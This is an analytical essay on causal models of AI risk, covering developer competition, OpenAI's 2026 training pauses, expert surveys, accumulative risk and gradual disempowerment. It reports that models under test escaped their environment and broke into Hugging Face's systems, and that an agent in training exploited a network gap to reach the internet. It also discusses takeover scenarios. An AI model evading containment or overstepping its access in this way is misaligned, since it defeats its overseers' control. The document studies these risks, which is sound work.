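If B's conduct stays fixed, A's restraint removes more than a third of the total risk. It still reduces the total if some customers move to B, and increases it only if B's chance rises above 17.3%, which happens when more than about 73% of A's customers move. A smaller cut is easier to offset. If A cut its chance only from 10% to 8%, the total would rise once about 20% of its customers had left.

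Each developer also affects the total risk less when there are many. If ten developers each carry a 10% risk, the total risk is 65%, and if one of them cuts its risk to 2%, the total falls only to 62%. This is closer to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's assumption that the risk stays about the same whatever any one agent does.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

When OpenAI revised its safety policy in April 2025, it said it may change its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). It promised not to make such changes lightly, and to keep its safeguards at "a level more protective".

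In a causal graph, this clause is an arrow from a rival's safeguards to OpenAI's. The promise to stay more protective than the rival sets a lower limit on OpenAI's safeguards, but that limit depends on how strong the rival's are. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, a developer at 8 could drop to 4 after a rival released a system at 3 and still keep the promise.

Whether the clause is reasonable depends on how the harms combine. If a rival's system already gives criminals everything they need for a certain attack, OpenAI's extra safeguards may prevent very little, because the harm is overdetermined. But if each developer's systems can cause their own accidents, each adds to the total risk. In the two-developer example, A's precautions lower the total from 19% to 11.8% even if B takes none, so B's carelessness gives A no safety reason to drop them.

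OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also promises, without mentioning rivals, that once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, the company will have safeguards in place during development and not just before release. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quotes the commitment to "halt further development" at that level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and notes that the policy is voluntary.

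In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. That would be a stricter test than the present one, but it is still a proposal, and the rewritten framework may or may not keep the clause about rivals.

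### Two pauses in 2026

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is a better test of competitive pressure than its written promises. In July, models it was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7, the company concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release next. Its largest planned run remained on hold. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and said its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. This is one of the few published figures for the resources that oversight requires, on which Critch and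 Christiano disagreed. Because the monitoring covers only part of OpenAI's computing, the figure does not mean that the company will grow 20% more slowly.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not follow. A few days before the announcement, it had said that it would not need to pause if it kept to the safeguards in its own report. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so OpenAI, too, had commercial reasons to keep going.

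The second pause was broader. On September 20, an AI agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The company said it did so because its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The pause ended on October 1 (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Later that month, the company decided to train its frontier models without internet access (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

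These events contradict the strong claim that competition makes it impossible for a leading developer to stop by itself. They are weaker evidence about longer pauses, because this one lasted only eleven days and customers had little reason to leave. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (2026), reported that ChatGPT and the company's services for software developers kept running normally. OpenAI also decided not to bill customers for the new monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026). The pause therefore did not test what happens when customers move to a rival.

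OpenAI was also protecting itself, since another break-in could have badly hurt the company. A harder test would be whether a developer would delay a profitable release for months to prevent harm that would fall mostly on other people. The delay to Astra's release comes closer to this, but the company also had its reputation to consider.

It is also unclear how OpenAI's pause affected other developers. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest AI companies all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour period on September 12, eight days before the pause began. According to the same Chinese newspaper report, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. It did this after security incidents of its own, so its caution is not evidence that OpenAI's restraint spread.

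Competition for researchers who care about safety can even favour caution, because a reckless developer may lose them while gaining customers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Several senior safety staff had already left.

### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent collection of expert opinion on the subject, found that experts consider competition one of the most serious AI risks. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm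 that might occur by 2030. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy.

Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for expected severity, tied for the highest score with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that competition would lead to a catastrophe if organisations and governments took no new measures, and about a 7% chance if they took practical and cost-effective measures.

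The drop is large even in proportion, since the chance of catastrophe fell by more than half for competition, compared with about 44% for dangerous capabilities and 43% for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts apparently think competition is easier to manage than those two risks, which is surprising given how often they mentioned race pressures as a reason the worst risks persist. Saeri and colleagues describe a collective-action problem, in which a developer that slows down is put at a disadvantage while everyone else shares the benefit.

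The figures warrant caution. The experts were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a proven record, and they rated only subjects they knew, which may have raised the scores. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competition was not among the five most common choices. Saeri and colleagues also left "practical measures" undefined, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another voluntary standards.

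The 16.6% is also hard to put into a causal graph, because the survey defined competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. A catastrophe caused by a rushed system with dangerous capabilities would therefore belong under both competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities, with competition as the earlier cause. The figure is the experts' estimate of how likely such a catastrophe is, not of how much the risk would fall if competition weakened and everything else stayed the same.

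### Competitive pressure as a variable

Competitive pressure can be a variable in a causal graph if its values have a definite meaning. One workable definition is the loss a developer would suffer if it released its next system a month later while its rivals carried on as planned. The loss could include customers, investment and staff, and it could be negative if the developer's caution attracted researchers who were worth more to it than the lost sales.

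Past delays provide some evidence about this quantity, but developers often delay a system because something has gone wrong, and the bad news may drive customers away by itself. A delay would be more informative if a government review forced it on one developer for reasons unrelated to the quality of its product. Even then, a month's delay might have little effect when rivals are far behind and a large effect when they are close, so researchers would have to estimate the pressure separately for each developer and period.

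A single variable for competition may also be too crude. In the race model, "competition" covers the number of teams, their enmity, the advantage of cutting corners and what the teams know about each other. Reducing enmity never makes the model's outcome worse. Merging teams usually helps, but in the case with μ = 5, merging five teams into two would raise the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 3%. The effect of an instruction to "reduce competition" therefore depends on which part is changed. Similarly, Critch concedes that researchers still have to work out what a "tolerable level" of pressure would be.

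Other interventions can also change how developers behave without changing the pressure to race. A developer that pauses slows itself down but leaves the reward for speed unchanged. A law that holds every developer to the same safety standard governs all their conduct at once. This may be as useful as changing the pressure, though developers will still gain by racing in whatever ways the law permits. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national requirements of this kind in the United States. An agreement to share the profits of the most successful system would change the pressure, because developers would lose less by finishing second.

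In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of the leading AI developers wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) called for collective action by developers together with government measures that "shift incentives". OpenAI promised specific proposals later, so it is not yet clear which arrows those measures would change.

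As with rival sellers, dated variables turn the loop between two developers into a chain:

B's speed this quarter → A's expected loss from waiting → A's speed next quarter → B's expected loss from waiting

An intervention on the pressure sets a developer's expected losses directly, so that they no longer depend on how fast the rival is moving. A profit-sharing agreement would do this only in part, because a developer might still fear losing staff or prestige. Researchers could test how far such a measure had worked by checking whether one developer's early release still led the others to release sooner than planned.

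## Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating disruptions

Competition among developers could lead to one disastrous accident, but it could also fill society with AI systems that each do limited damage. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that this damage could accumulate into an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or irreversible decline.

Most writers on existential risk from AI imagine a sudden event in which a superintelligent AI, far more capable than any human, pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival and takes control. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips kills everyone, because people might switch it off and their bodies contain material it could use. Kasirzadeh calls this view the decisive hypothesis.

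Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, until a triggering event causes a permanent collapse. She compares this to the build-up of greenhouse gases. If she is right, researchers who study disinformation or surveillance are also studying the early stages of an existential risk, although they have mostly worked separately from existential risk researchers.

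### A perfect storm in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040. Personalised propaganda and faked videos have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and link them into networks that attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Both democratic and authoritarian governments watch their citizens constantly, so people censor themselves and trust the state less. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. AI systems single out some people for unjustified scrutiny, which violates their rights and deepens existing inequalities.

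An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Faults in AI systems spread to hospitals and communications, and governments busy with their own crises cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

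The scenario fits the hypothesis imperfectly. Kasirzadeh writes that "a modest perturbation" could bring down a fragile society, but a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would severely strain even a healthy one. The attack also results from the same insecurity that weakened society, so a causal graph needs arrows from insecurity to both resilience and the trigger. Launching the attack also passes the but-for test.

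Some parts of the scenario also go well beyond present evidence. The trial of covert political persuasion, for instance, moved opinion by only about 1 percentage point over eight weeks.

### One source or many

Kasirzadeh draws a causal diagram for each hypothesis. In the decisive diagram, the effects of a superintelligence spread through squares representing parts of society, such as financial markets and supply chains. The squares it has already affected are red, the rest are grey, and thick red lines show its strongest effects. In the accumulative diagram, hexagons represent clusters of problems, such as manipulation or economic instability. Inside them, circles and squares represent the people, communities and institutions that deal with AI, and red diamonds mark the crises that develop as the clusters affect one another.

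She draws three differences between the two:

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems with local effects |
| Spread | Rapidly through the whole of society | Along particular paths between clusters |
| Course | Immediate acceleration in one direction | Gradual build-up of disruptions that interact |

The difference in source matters most for prevention, because removing the superintelligence from the decisive diagram prevents the catastrophe, while the accumulative diagram has no single source to remove. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends central control of advanced AI development for decisive risks and a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their data for accumulative risks.

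*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a simpler diagram, in which capable AI leads to widespread use, then job losses, and finally people who cannot afford basic needs. Capable AI is largely desirable, so few people would want to remove the first cause. The paper therefore places most risk management later in the chain, in how society adopts AI and whether society meets people's needs.

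### The shock or the erosion

Neither of Kasirzadeh's diagrams contains numbers, but a small model shows how erosion and a trigger could work together. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100. Disruptions remove 6 points a year and recovery restores 4, so:

resilience after t years = 100 − 6t + 4t = 100 − 2t

A shock of size 30 destroys the society if its resilience is 30 or lower, and otherwise does no lasting damage. The society would survive the shock in year 10, when its resilience is 80, and in year 34, when it is 32. From year 35, when resilience has fallen to 30, the same shock would destroy it.

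Both the shock and the erosion pass the but-for test, as the lightning and the match do in the wet forest. The society would have survived the year without the shock, and it would have survived the shock if it had not already been eroded. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) includes both in its account of a global crisis, in which fast trigger events combine with slow stresses to push a system out of its equilibrium.

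They are not equally good places to intervene, however:

| Change to the example | Shock is fatal from |
|---|---|
| None | Year 35 |
| Shock half as large | Year 43 |
| Recovery of 5 a year | Year 70 |
| Recovery of 6 a year | Never |

Halving the shock gains eight years, and halving the net loss gains 35. Recovery of 6 a year removes the danger, because resilience then stays at 100. Shocks also recur, so if each year brings a 10% chance of one, a society that prevents a fatal shock will wait only ten years on average for the next. The erosion is also easier to foresee. According to the Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024), stresses are somewhat predictable because they build up over years or decades.

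The extra recovery has to begin early enough. If recovery rises to 6 only in year 30, resilience stays at 40, which is enough to survive a shock of 30 but not one of 40. If it rises in year 35, resilience stays at 30 and the original shock can still destroy the society.

Suppose that in this model five clusters of problems each cause 1.2 of the 6 points the society loses every year. Removing any one cluster reduces the loss after recovery to 0.8 points a year, so the shock is not fatal until year 88. Removing any two makes recovery exceed the loss, so the shock never becomes fatal. Each cluster is therefore a but-for cause of a collapse in year 40, but not of one in year 90.

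Kasirzadeh expects society to become less able to correct itself as disruptions accumulate. If recovery is 4% of current resilience instead of a fixed 4 points, it shrinks as the society weakens, and the shock is fatal from year 23 onward. Feedback could also counteract this decline, and Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that her scenario includes only feedback that reinforces it.

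A regulator who counted disasters would see nothing wrong until the system collapsed. Kate Vredenburgh gives an example from banking in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from others, so early failures did not lead to stricter rules. The system withstood shocks until reserves fell too low.

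Central banks now use stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a hypothetical shock. In the example, a stress test with a shock of 30 would show a margin of 50 points in year 10 but only 10 in year 30.

Vredenburgh adds that a regulator who judges each new AI system separately may approve them all, even if together they are dangerous enough to warrant caution.

### Adding up harms that interact

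An assessor might try to find the total risk by studying each harm separately and adding the results. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, explain when this works. Write L₁ and L₂ for the losses from two harms and E for the expected value, the average over everything that might happen. Then:

E(L₁ + L₂) = E(L₁) + E(L₂)

This is true even if the harms tend to occur together. But the assessor has to estimate the loss from each harm assuming the other is also present, because one may increase the loss from the other.

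Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a power outage that costs $10 billion, and a 20% chance of a disinformation campaign that costs $5 billion. Studied separately, each has an expected loss of $1 billion. But an outage during a campaign might cost $40 billion, because people would ignore emergency instructions.

| Cost of an outage during a campaign | When outages happen | Chance of both in a year | Expected total loss |
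|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Independently of campaigns | 2% | $2 billion |
| $10 billion | Only during campaigns | 10% | $2 billion |
| $40 billion | Independently of campaigns | 2% | $2.6 billion |
| $40 billion | Only during campaigns | 10% | $5 billion |

If campaigns do not affect the cost of outages, the expected total is $2 billion however often the two coincide, but very bad years become more common as they coincide more often. In the cybercrime models, correlation alone changed the expected loss because the factors were multiplied rather than added. If campaigns raise the cost of outages and every outage happens during a campaign, the separate estimates add up to only 40% of the true expected total.

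When a collapse depends on a threshold, estimating its probability separately for each harm can be useless, unlike estimating expected loss. If two harms each take 40 points from a resilience of 100, either one alone leaves 60, which is enough to withstand a shock of 30. Together they leave 20, so the same shock causes a collapse. Two assessors who each studied one harm would both correctly report that it could not cause a collapse by itself.

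The total harm can also be smaller than the sum of the individual harms. If an outage and a riot would each close the same factory for the same week, adding the two losses counts the closure twice. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore reject the idea that systemic risk must differ from the sum of its parts. Whether it differs depends on how the harms affect each other and which safeguards still work.

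### Bales on polycrisis

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) breaks the idea into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, their combined effect will be much worse than the sum of their separate effects, and the result will be or cause an existential catastrophe. Bales argues that each claim is plausible enough to deserve further study, but does not try to show that this outcome is likely.

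The main argument that harms interact is that some reduce society's capacity to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality may produce frustrated groups who try to overthrow the elite. Repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, as Covid-19 did to British hospitals at its peaks. Rich people who can buy protection have less reason to solve the problems, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problems are.

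This suggests a simpler causal graph than one connecting every harm to every other. Connecting ten harms directly could take up to 90 arrows, but only 20 are needed if each harm affects the others through a single variable for society's capacity. Modellers would still have to index the variables by time to avoid a loop. But a single variable may be too crude, since Bales thinks AI could weaken some states while strengthening others.

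Unlike Kasirzadeh, Bales does not require a final shock. Power could become permanently concentrated in a few hands, or competition could gradually end human control, as in Critch's production web. Either could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Bales also considers an AI takeover that succeeds only because society is already too weak to resist it. This would combine Kasirzadeh's two hypotheses, since gradual erosion would make the decisive event possible.

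Bales deliberately focuses on cases where things go badly and sets aside interactions that reduce harm, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. This is reasonable for exploring a danger, but the paper therefore cannot show that AI's harms would make one another worse on balance.

### Recovery and complexity

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, so humanity might also recover from a future collapse. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites Covid-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere.

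Her reply shows that a crisis can spread quickly, but not that its damage would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki keep these questions apart:

P(existential outcome through a catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery, given the catastrophe)

If the two chances on the right are 10% and 2%, the result is 0.2%. Interconnection could double the chance of a catastrophe without affecting the chance of recovery. It could even help recovery if less affected regions can send aid. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that a society's failure to recover by a certain date does not prove it never will.

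Archaeological evidence gives the objection some support. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) used radiocarbon dates to estimate human activity and studied 154 population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years. Populations that had downturns more often were better at withstanding and recovering from them.

The resilience example can include this effect. If every shock the society survives prompts reforms that add 10 points, a shock every five years offsets the net loss of 2 points a year. The society then stays strong, whereas one that went 35 years without a shock would not survive its first shock.

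This is weak evidence about 2040, since prehistoric farmers and hunter-gatherers did not depend on power grids or global trade. The median downturn lasted 98 years, so even a recoverable collapse could mean generations of hardship.

The other objection is that the accumulative model is too complex to be useful, because nobody could track or predict the combined effects of so many disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is an advantage because it reflects how the world works and can guide the monitoring of thresholds and early warning signs.

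This reply is less convincing, because a realistic model is of little use if nobody can estimate its quantities. Monitoring thresholds also requires knowing roughly where they are, and Kasirzadeh leaves that to future work. Bank regulators can run stress tests because they know what to measure and how much capital a bank needs. Vredenburgh acknowledges that researchers have not yet developed comparable tests for society's vulnerability to AI.

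Some decisions do not require the whole model, which is a better answer to the objection. In the resilience example, faster recovery delays or removes the danger whatever the size of the shock, so a government that knew only that resilience was falling would still have a reason to invest in it. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend measures such as spare capacity and independent communications, but warn that safeguards that depend on the same infrastructure may fail together.

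### Missing numbers and missing tests

Kasirzadeh also plots the severity of each kind of risk against time. The decisive line rises abruptly, while the accumulative line climbs in a zigzag with small recoveries. The time axis has no units, and she describes it as purely illustrative. Her causal diagrams do not give a unit for resilience, the rates at which clusters affect one another, or the thresholds at which crises begin.

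Rough guesses would not fill these gaps, because the year from which a shock is fatal depends on the difference between loss and recovery. In the resilience example, that year is 35 if the yearly loss is 6, as estimated, but 50 if the true loss is 10% lower and 27 if it is 10% higher.

It is also unclear what evidence would count against the hypothesis. The zigzag allows for temporary recoveries, so a good decade would not refute it. Surviving a severe shock would not refute it either, since resilience might not have fallen far enough yet. Kasirzadeh calls for simulations and for checks against historical data, but a simulation can be tested only if it predicts something observable before a collapse. For example, it might predict that power companies will take longer to restore electricity after outages of similar size as they rely more on AI.

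## Gradual disempowerment and the problem of feedback

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, a shock destroys a society that smaller harms have already weakened. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a decline that needs no shock. AI takes over more and more of the work and decisions that people handle now. The economy may boom, and each AI system may do what its owner asks, but people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government. If the loss became permanent, Kulveit and colleagues would count it as an existential catastrophe, and they think it could end in human extinction.

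"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that a loss of human influence in one part of society causes losses in others, which in turn enlarge the first. A causal graph of this argument contains loops, so a standard Bayesian network cannot represent it directly.

### Institutions that need people

The argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and governments produce results that broadly suit people, but nothing guarantees this.
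2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
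5. The systems depend on each other, so a loss of human influence in one can cause losses in the others.
6. If the losses go far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may struggle even to stay alive.

The second claim matters most, because it explains how institutions could stop serving people without anyone deciding that they should. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Customers can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and most customers can afford it because they have jobs too. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to keep the police reasonably content, since they could refuse to put down a protest.

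States that live on oil revenue give some idea of what happens when this dependence weakens. They need their citizens' taxes less, and Kulveit and colleagues cite research on how such states can act more independently of their citizens. But an oil state still needs people to staff its offices and army, so the comparison can't show how a government would behave if AI did those jobs too.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroys its followers eventually runs out of them. This limit would weaken if AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to one another. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later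 models. Other companies' models now imitate Sydney after only a few lines of prompting. The example shows that a character can spread between models through training data, though Sydney did little harm and spread with a lot of human help.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice. In their simplified model, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them, so rising pay would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

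In the dispute over the production web, Christiano argued that people who own shares might keep their influence after losing their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues cite a counterexample from the writer Beren Millidge. The English landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This example supports a fear of relative disempowerment more than a fear of absolute disempowerment.

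### Six arrows between three systems

An appendix to the paper describes how each of the three systems affects the other two:

| Arrow | How one system influences the other |
|---|---|
| Economy → state | Lobbying, campaign donations, politicians' need for prosperity |
| State → economy | Taxes, regulation, property rights |
| Economy → culture | Advertising, ownership of media companies |
| Culture → economy | What people buy and which careers they respect |
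| State → culture | Schools, censorship, public funding |
| Culture → state | Public opinion, votes, pressure for reform |

These six arrows form five loops. Three loops each connect a pair of systems, and the other two run through all three systems in opposite directions. In the loop between the economy and the state, for example, companies that profit from automation lobby for looser rules, automate more under those rules, and then have more money for lobbying.

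The same arrows can also represent one system correcting another, as when a state regulates a market. Kulveit and colleagues reply that one system can influence another for any purpose. For example, tobacco companies used their money for decades to shape both government policy and public attitudes.

They add that a remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes people's jobs and the state pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need. But they now depend on the state's payments, while the state no longer depends on their taxes. Whether people end up with more or less influence depends on how strong each effect is, which the arrows in the diagram do not show.

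### Equations that refer to each other

Imagine scales from 0 to 100 for people's influence over the economy and over politics. Automation causes a lasting first loss of d points of economic influence. Each point of economic influence lost costs a points of political influence, and each point of political influence lost costs b points of economic influence. Write x for the total economic loss and y for the total political loss:

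x = d + b × y

y = a × x

Each equation refers to the other's result, so no order of calculation will work. Putting the second equation into the first solves both:

x = d / (1 − ab)

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the total economic loss is 1.43d. Adding up the trips round the loop, d + 0.3d + 0.09d and so on, gives the same total.

This answer describes an equilibrium, a state that no longer changes. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, explain that intervening in such a state means holding one variable at a chosen value indefinitely while the others adjust until they stop changing. Their example is a row of weights joined by springs. If someone clamps one weight in a new position, friction eventually brings the others to rest in new positions, and the causal model predicts where.

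Suppose a constitutional reform protected people's political influence completely. The modeller replaces the equation for y with y = 0, which leaves x = d. The reform cuts the economic loss from 1.43d to d, or by 30%, although it does nothing about automation itself.

To do this, the modeller must know which equation belongs to which variable. Rewriting the pair as x = y / a and y = (x − d) / b does not change the solution. But anyone who took these as the causal equations and set y to 0 would get x = 0 and wrongly predict that political reform restores all the economic influence. Mooij and colleagues therefore label each equation with the variable it determines.

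Data on economic and political influence may not show whether each affects the other. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, show that two variables that affect each other can produce exactly the same pattern of data as two variables where only one affects the other, if the random disturbances are normally distributed. The models differ only in what they predict about interventions. If a survey found that people with little economic influence also have little political influence, a feedback loop would explain this no better than a one-way effect in either direction.

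The equations also make the warning about state incomes more precise. Suppose automation causes an initial economic loss of 10 points, and a is 0.5 and b is 0.6, so the total loss is 14.3 points. An income from the state halves the initial loss to 5. But people who rely on that income have more to lose when their political influence declines, so b rises. The income leaves people better off only if b stays below 1.3. The total economic loss is 10 points if b rises to 1, and 16.7 if it rises to 1.4.

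### When a solution exists and when society reaches it

A model without loops always has exactly one solution, but Bongers and colleagues show that a model with loops can have one, several or none. To test whether linear equations like these have exactly one solution, the modeller subtracts the matrix of arrow strengths from the identity matrix and checks whether the result has an inverse. With two variables, it has an inverse as long as ab is not 1. If ab is 1, every trip round the loop adds another full d, so the loss has no resting value.

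Larger systems can fail the test even if every pair passes it. Suppose each point of influence lost in the economy, culture or the state causes a loss of half a point in each of the other two. For any two of them alone, ab is 0.25 and the loop adds a third to the initial loss. With all three connected, there is no solution, because the losses that return to the economy equal everything it has lost. If each arrow had a strength of 0.4 instead, an initial loss of d would grow to 1.19d in a pair and to 2.14d with all three connected. This supports the fifth claim, since studying the systems two at a time would greatly underestimate the loss.

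The formula can give a unique solution that is still wrong. With a = 1.2 and b = 0.9, ab is 1.08 and x = −12.5d, which would mean that losing influence leaves people with more of it. Mooij and colleagues distinguish whether an equilibrium exists from whether the system ever reaches it. In a standard model of rabbits and wolves, there are population sizes at which neither species would grow or shrink, but from other starting points the two populations rise and fall around those sizes for ever.

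Dated variables remove the loop, as they did for rival sellers' prices, and show what happens. Let this year's economic loss determine this year's political loss, and let that determine next year's economic loss:

x next year = d + b × y this year

y this year = a × x this year

Kalinin (2026) argues in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* that when influence takes time to travel, a cycle among variables at a single moment appears only because the model leaves out time. Kalinin accepts that cyclic models are still valid for describing equilibria if they have suitable solutions.

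If the first loss is 1 point, the economic loss in the strong loop reaches 14.5 points after 10 years and 46 after 20. The equations contain no upper limit, but people cannot lose more political influence than they have. They have none left in year 27, and the economic loss stops at 91 points a year later.

Unlike the equilibrium, the dated equations show how quickly the loss builds up. But to use them, the modeller has to know how long each effect takes. For slow changes in society, a and b are already hard to estimate without the delays.

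### The return arrow in a step-by-step pathway

A modeller could avoid both cycles and dates by drawing a single path from cause to harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* does this for six risks, including gradual loss of control. For each risk, it names a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws a flowchart of the steps between them. For a biological weapon, the hazard is a model with dangerous knowledge, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

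The approach is practical because each step suggests a specific safeguard. But gradual disempowerment has no obvious moment of release, and a path from a source to a final harm leaves out feedback to earlier steps unless the modeller adds it. The paper recommends traditional risk management for linear risks and methods such as STPA for non-linear ones, which can involve feedback loops.

The stronger the feedback, the more of the total economic loss a step-by-step pathway misses. Suppose a pathway runs from automation to a loss of economic influence, then to a loss of political influence, then to a further economic loss, and ends there. It counts an economic loss of d + abd. If ab is 0.3, this comes to 1.3d, which is 91% of the true total. If ab is 0.9, it comes to 1.9d, but the true total is 10d. A step-by-step pathway is therefore a good approximation only when feedback is weak, and the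 cases that worry Kulveit and colleagues most are those where it is strong.

The path also makes the order of events look more certain than it is. Companies might gain political influence first and use it to speed up automation, or culture might change before either happens. In the six-arrow graph, an initial loss in any of the three systems spreads to the other two.

### Conflict, mobilisation and reversal

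Feedback loops can also limit losses. In August 2026, Jedlička objected that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that makes matters worse, and imagine a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Technological upheaval has often led to organised resistance. English textile workers attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, workers in creative industries have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI.

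Jedlička thinks resistance to AI could be stronger than in these precedents, since many of the workers who stand to lose are skilled professionals who may be better able to organise. People whose jobs depend on the AI industry might form a bloc to defend it. A uniform worldwide decline is also less likely because the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government keeps tighter control over how companies use AI.

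People may also react before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life that occurs because people expect extremely powerful AI, whether or not anyone has built it. If many people believe a prediction of disempowerment, they could therefore act to prevent the disempowerment and make the prediction false.

A counter-reaction is easy to add to the equations. Suppose every point of economic influence lost provokes strikes, laws or votes that win back c points:

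x = d + b × y − c × x

The solution becomes:

x = d / (1 + c − ab)

With a = 1.2, b = 0.9 and c = 0.3, the total is about 4.5d. The table shows the economic loss if d is 1 point and the counter-reaction responds to the previous year's loss:

| Year | Weak loop (ab = 0.3) | Strong loop (ab = 1.08) | Strong loop with c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
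| 10 | 1.4 | 14.5 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 45.8 | 4.5 |
| Eventually | 1.4 | 91.0 | 4.5 |

A fairly modest reaction reduces near-total disempowerment to a loss of less than 5 points. The reaction can be weaker than the loop, as long as it exceeds 0.08, the amount by which ab is greater than 1. With c = 0.1, just above that threshold, the total would still be 50d.

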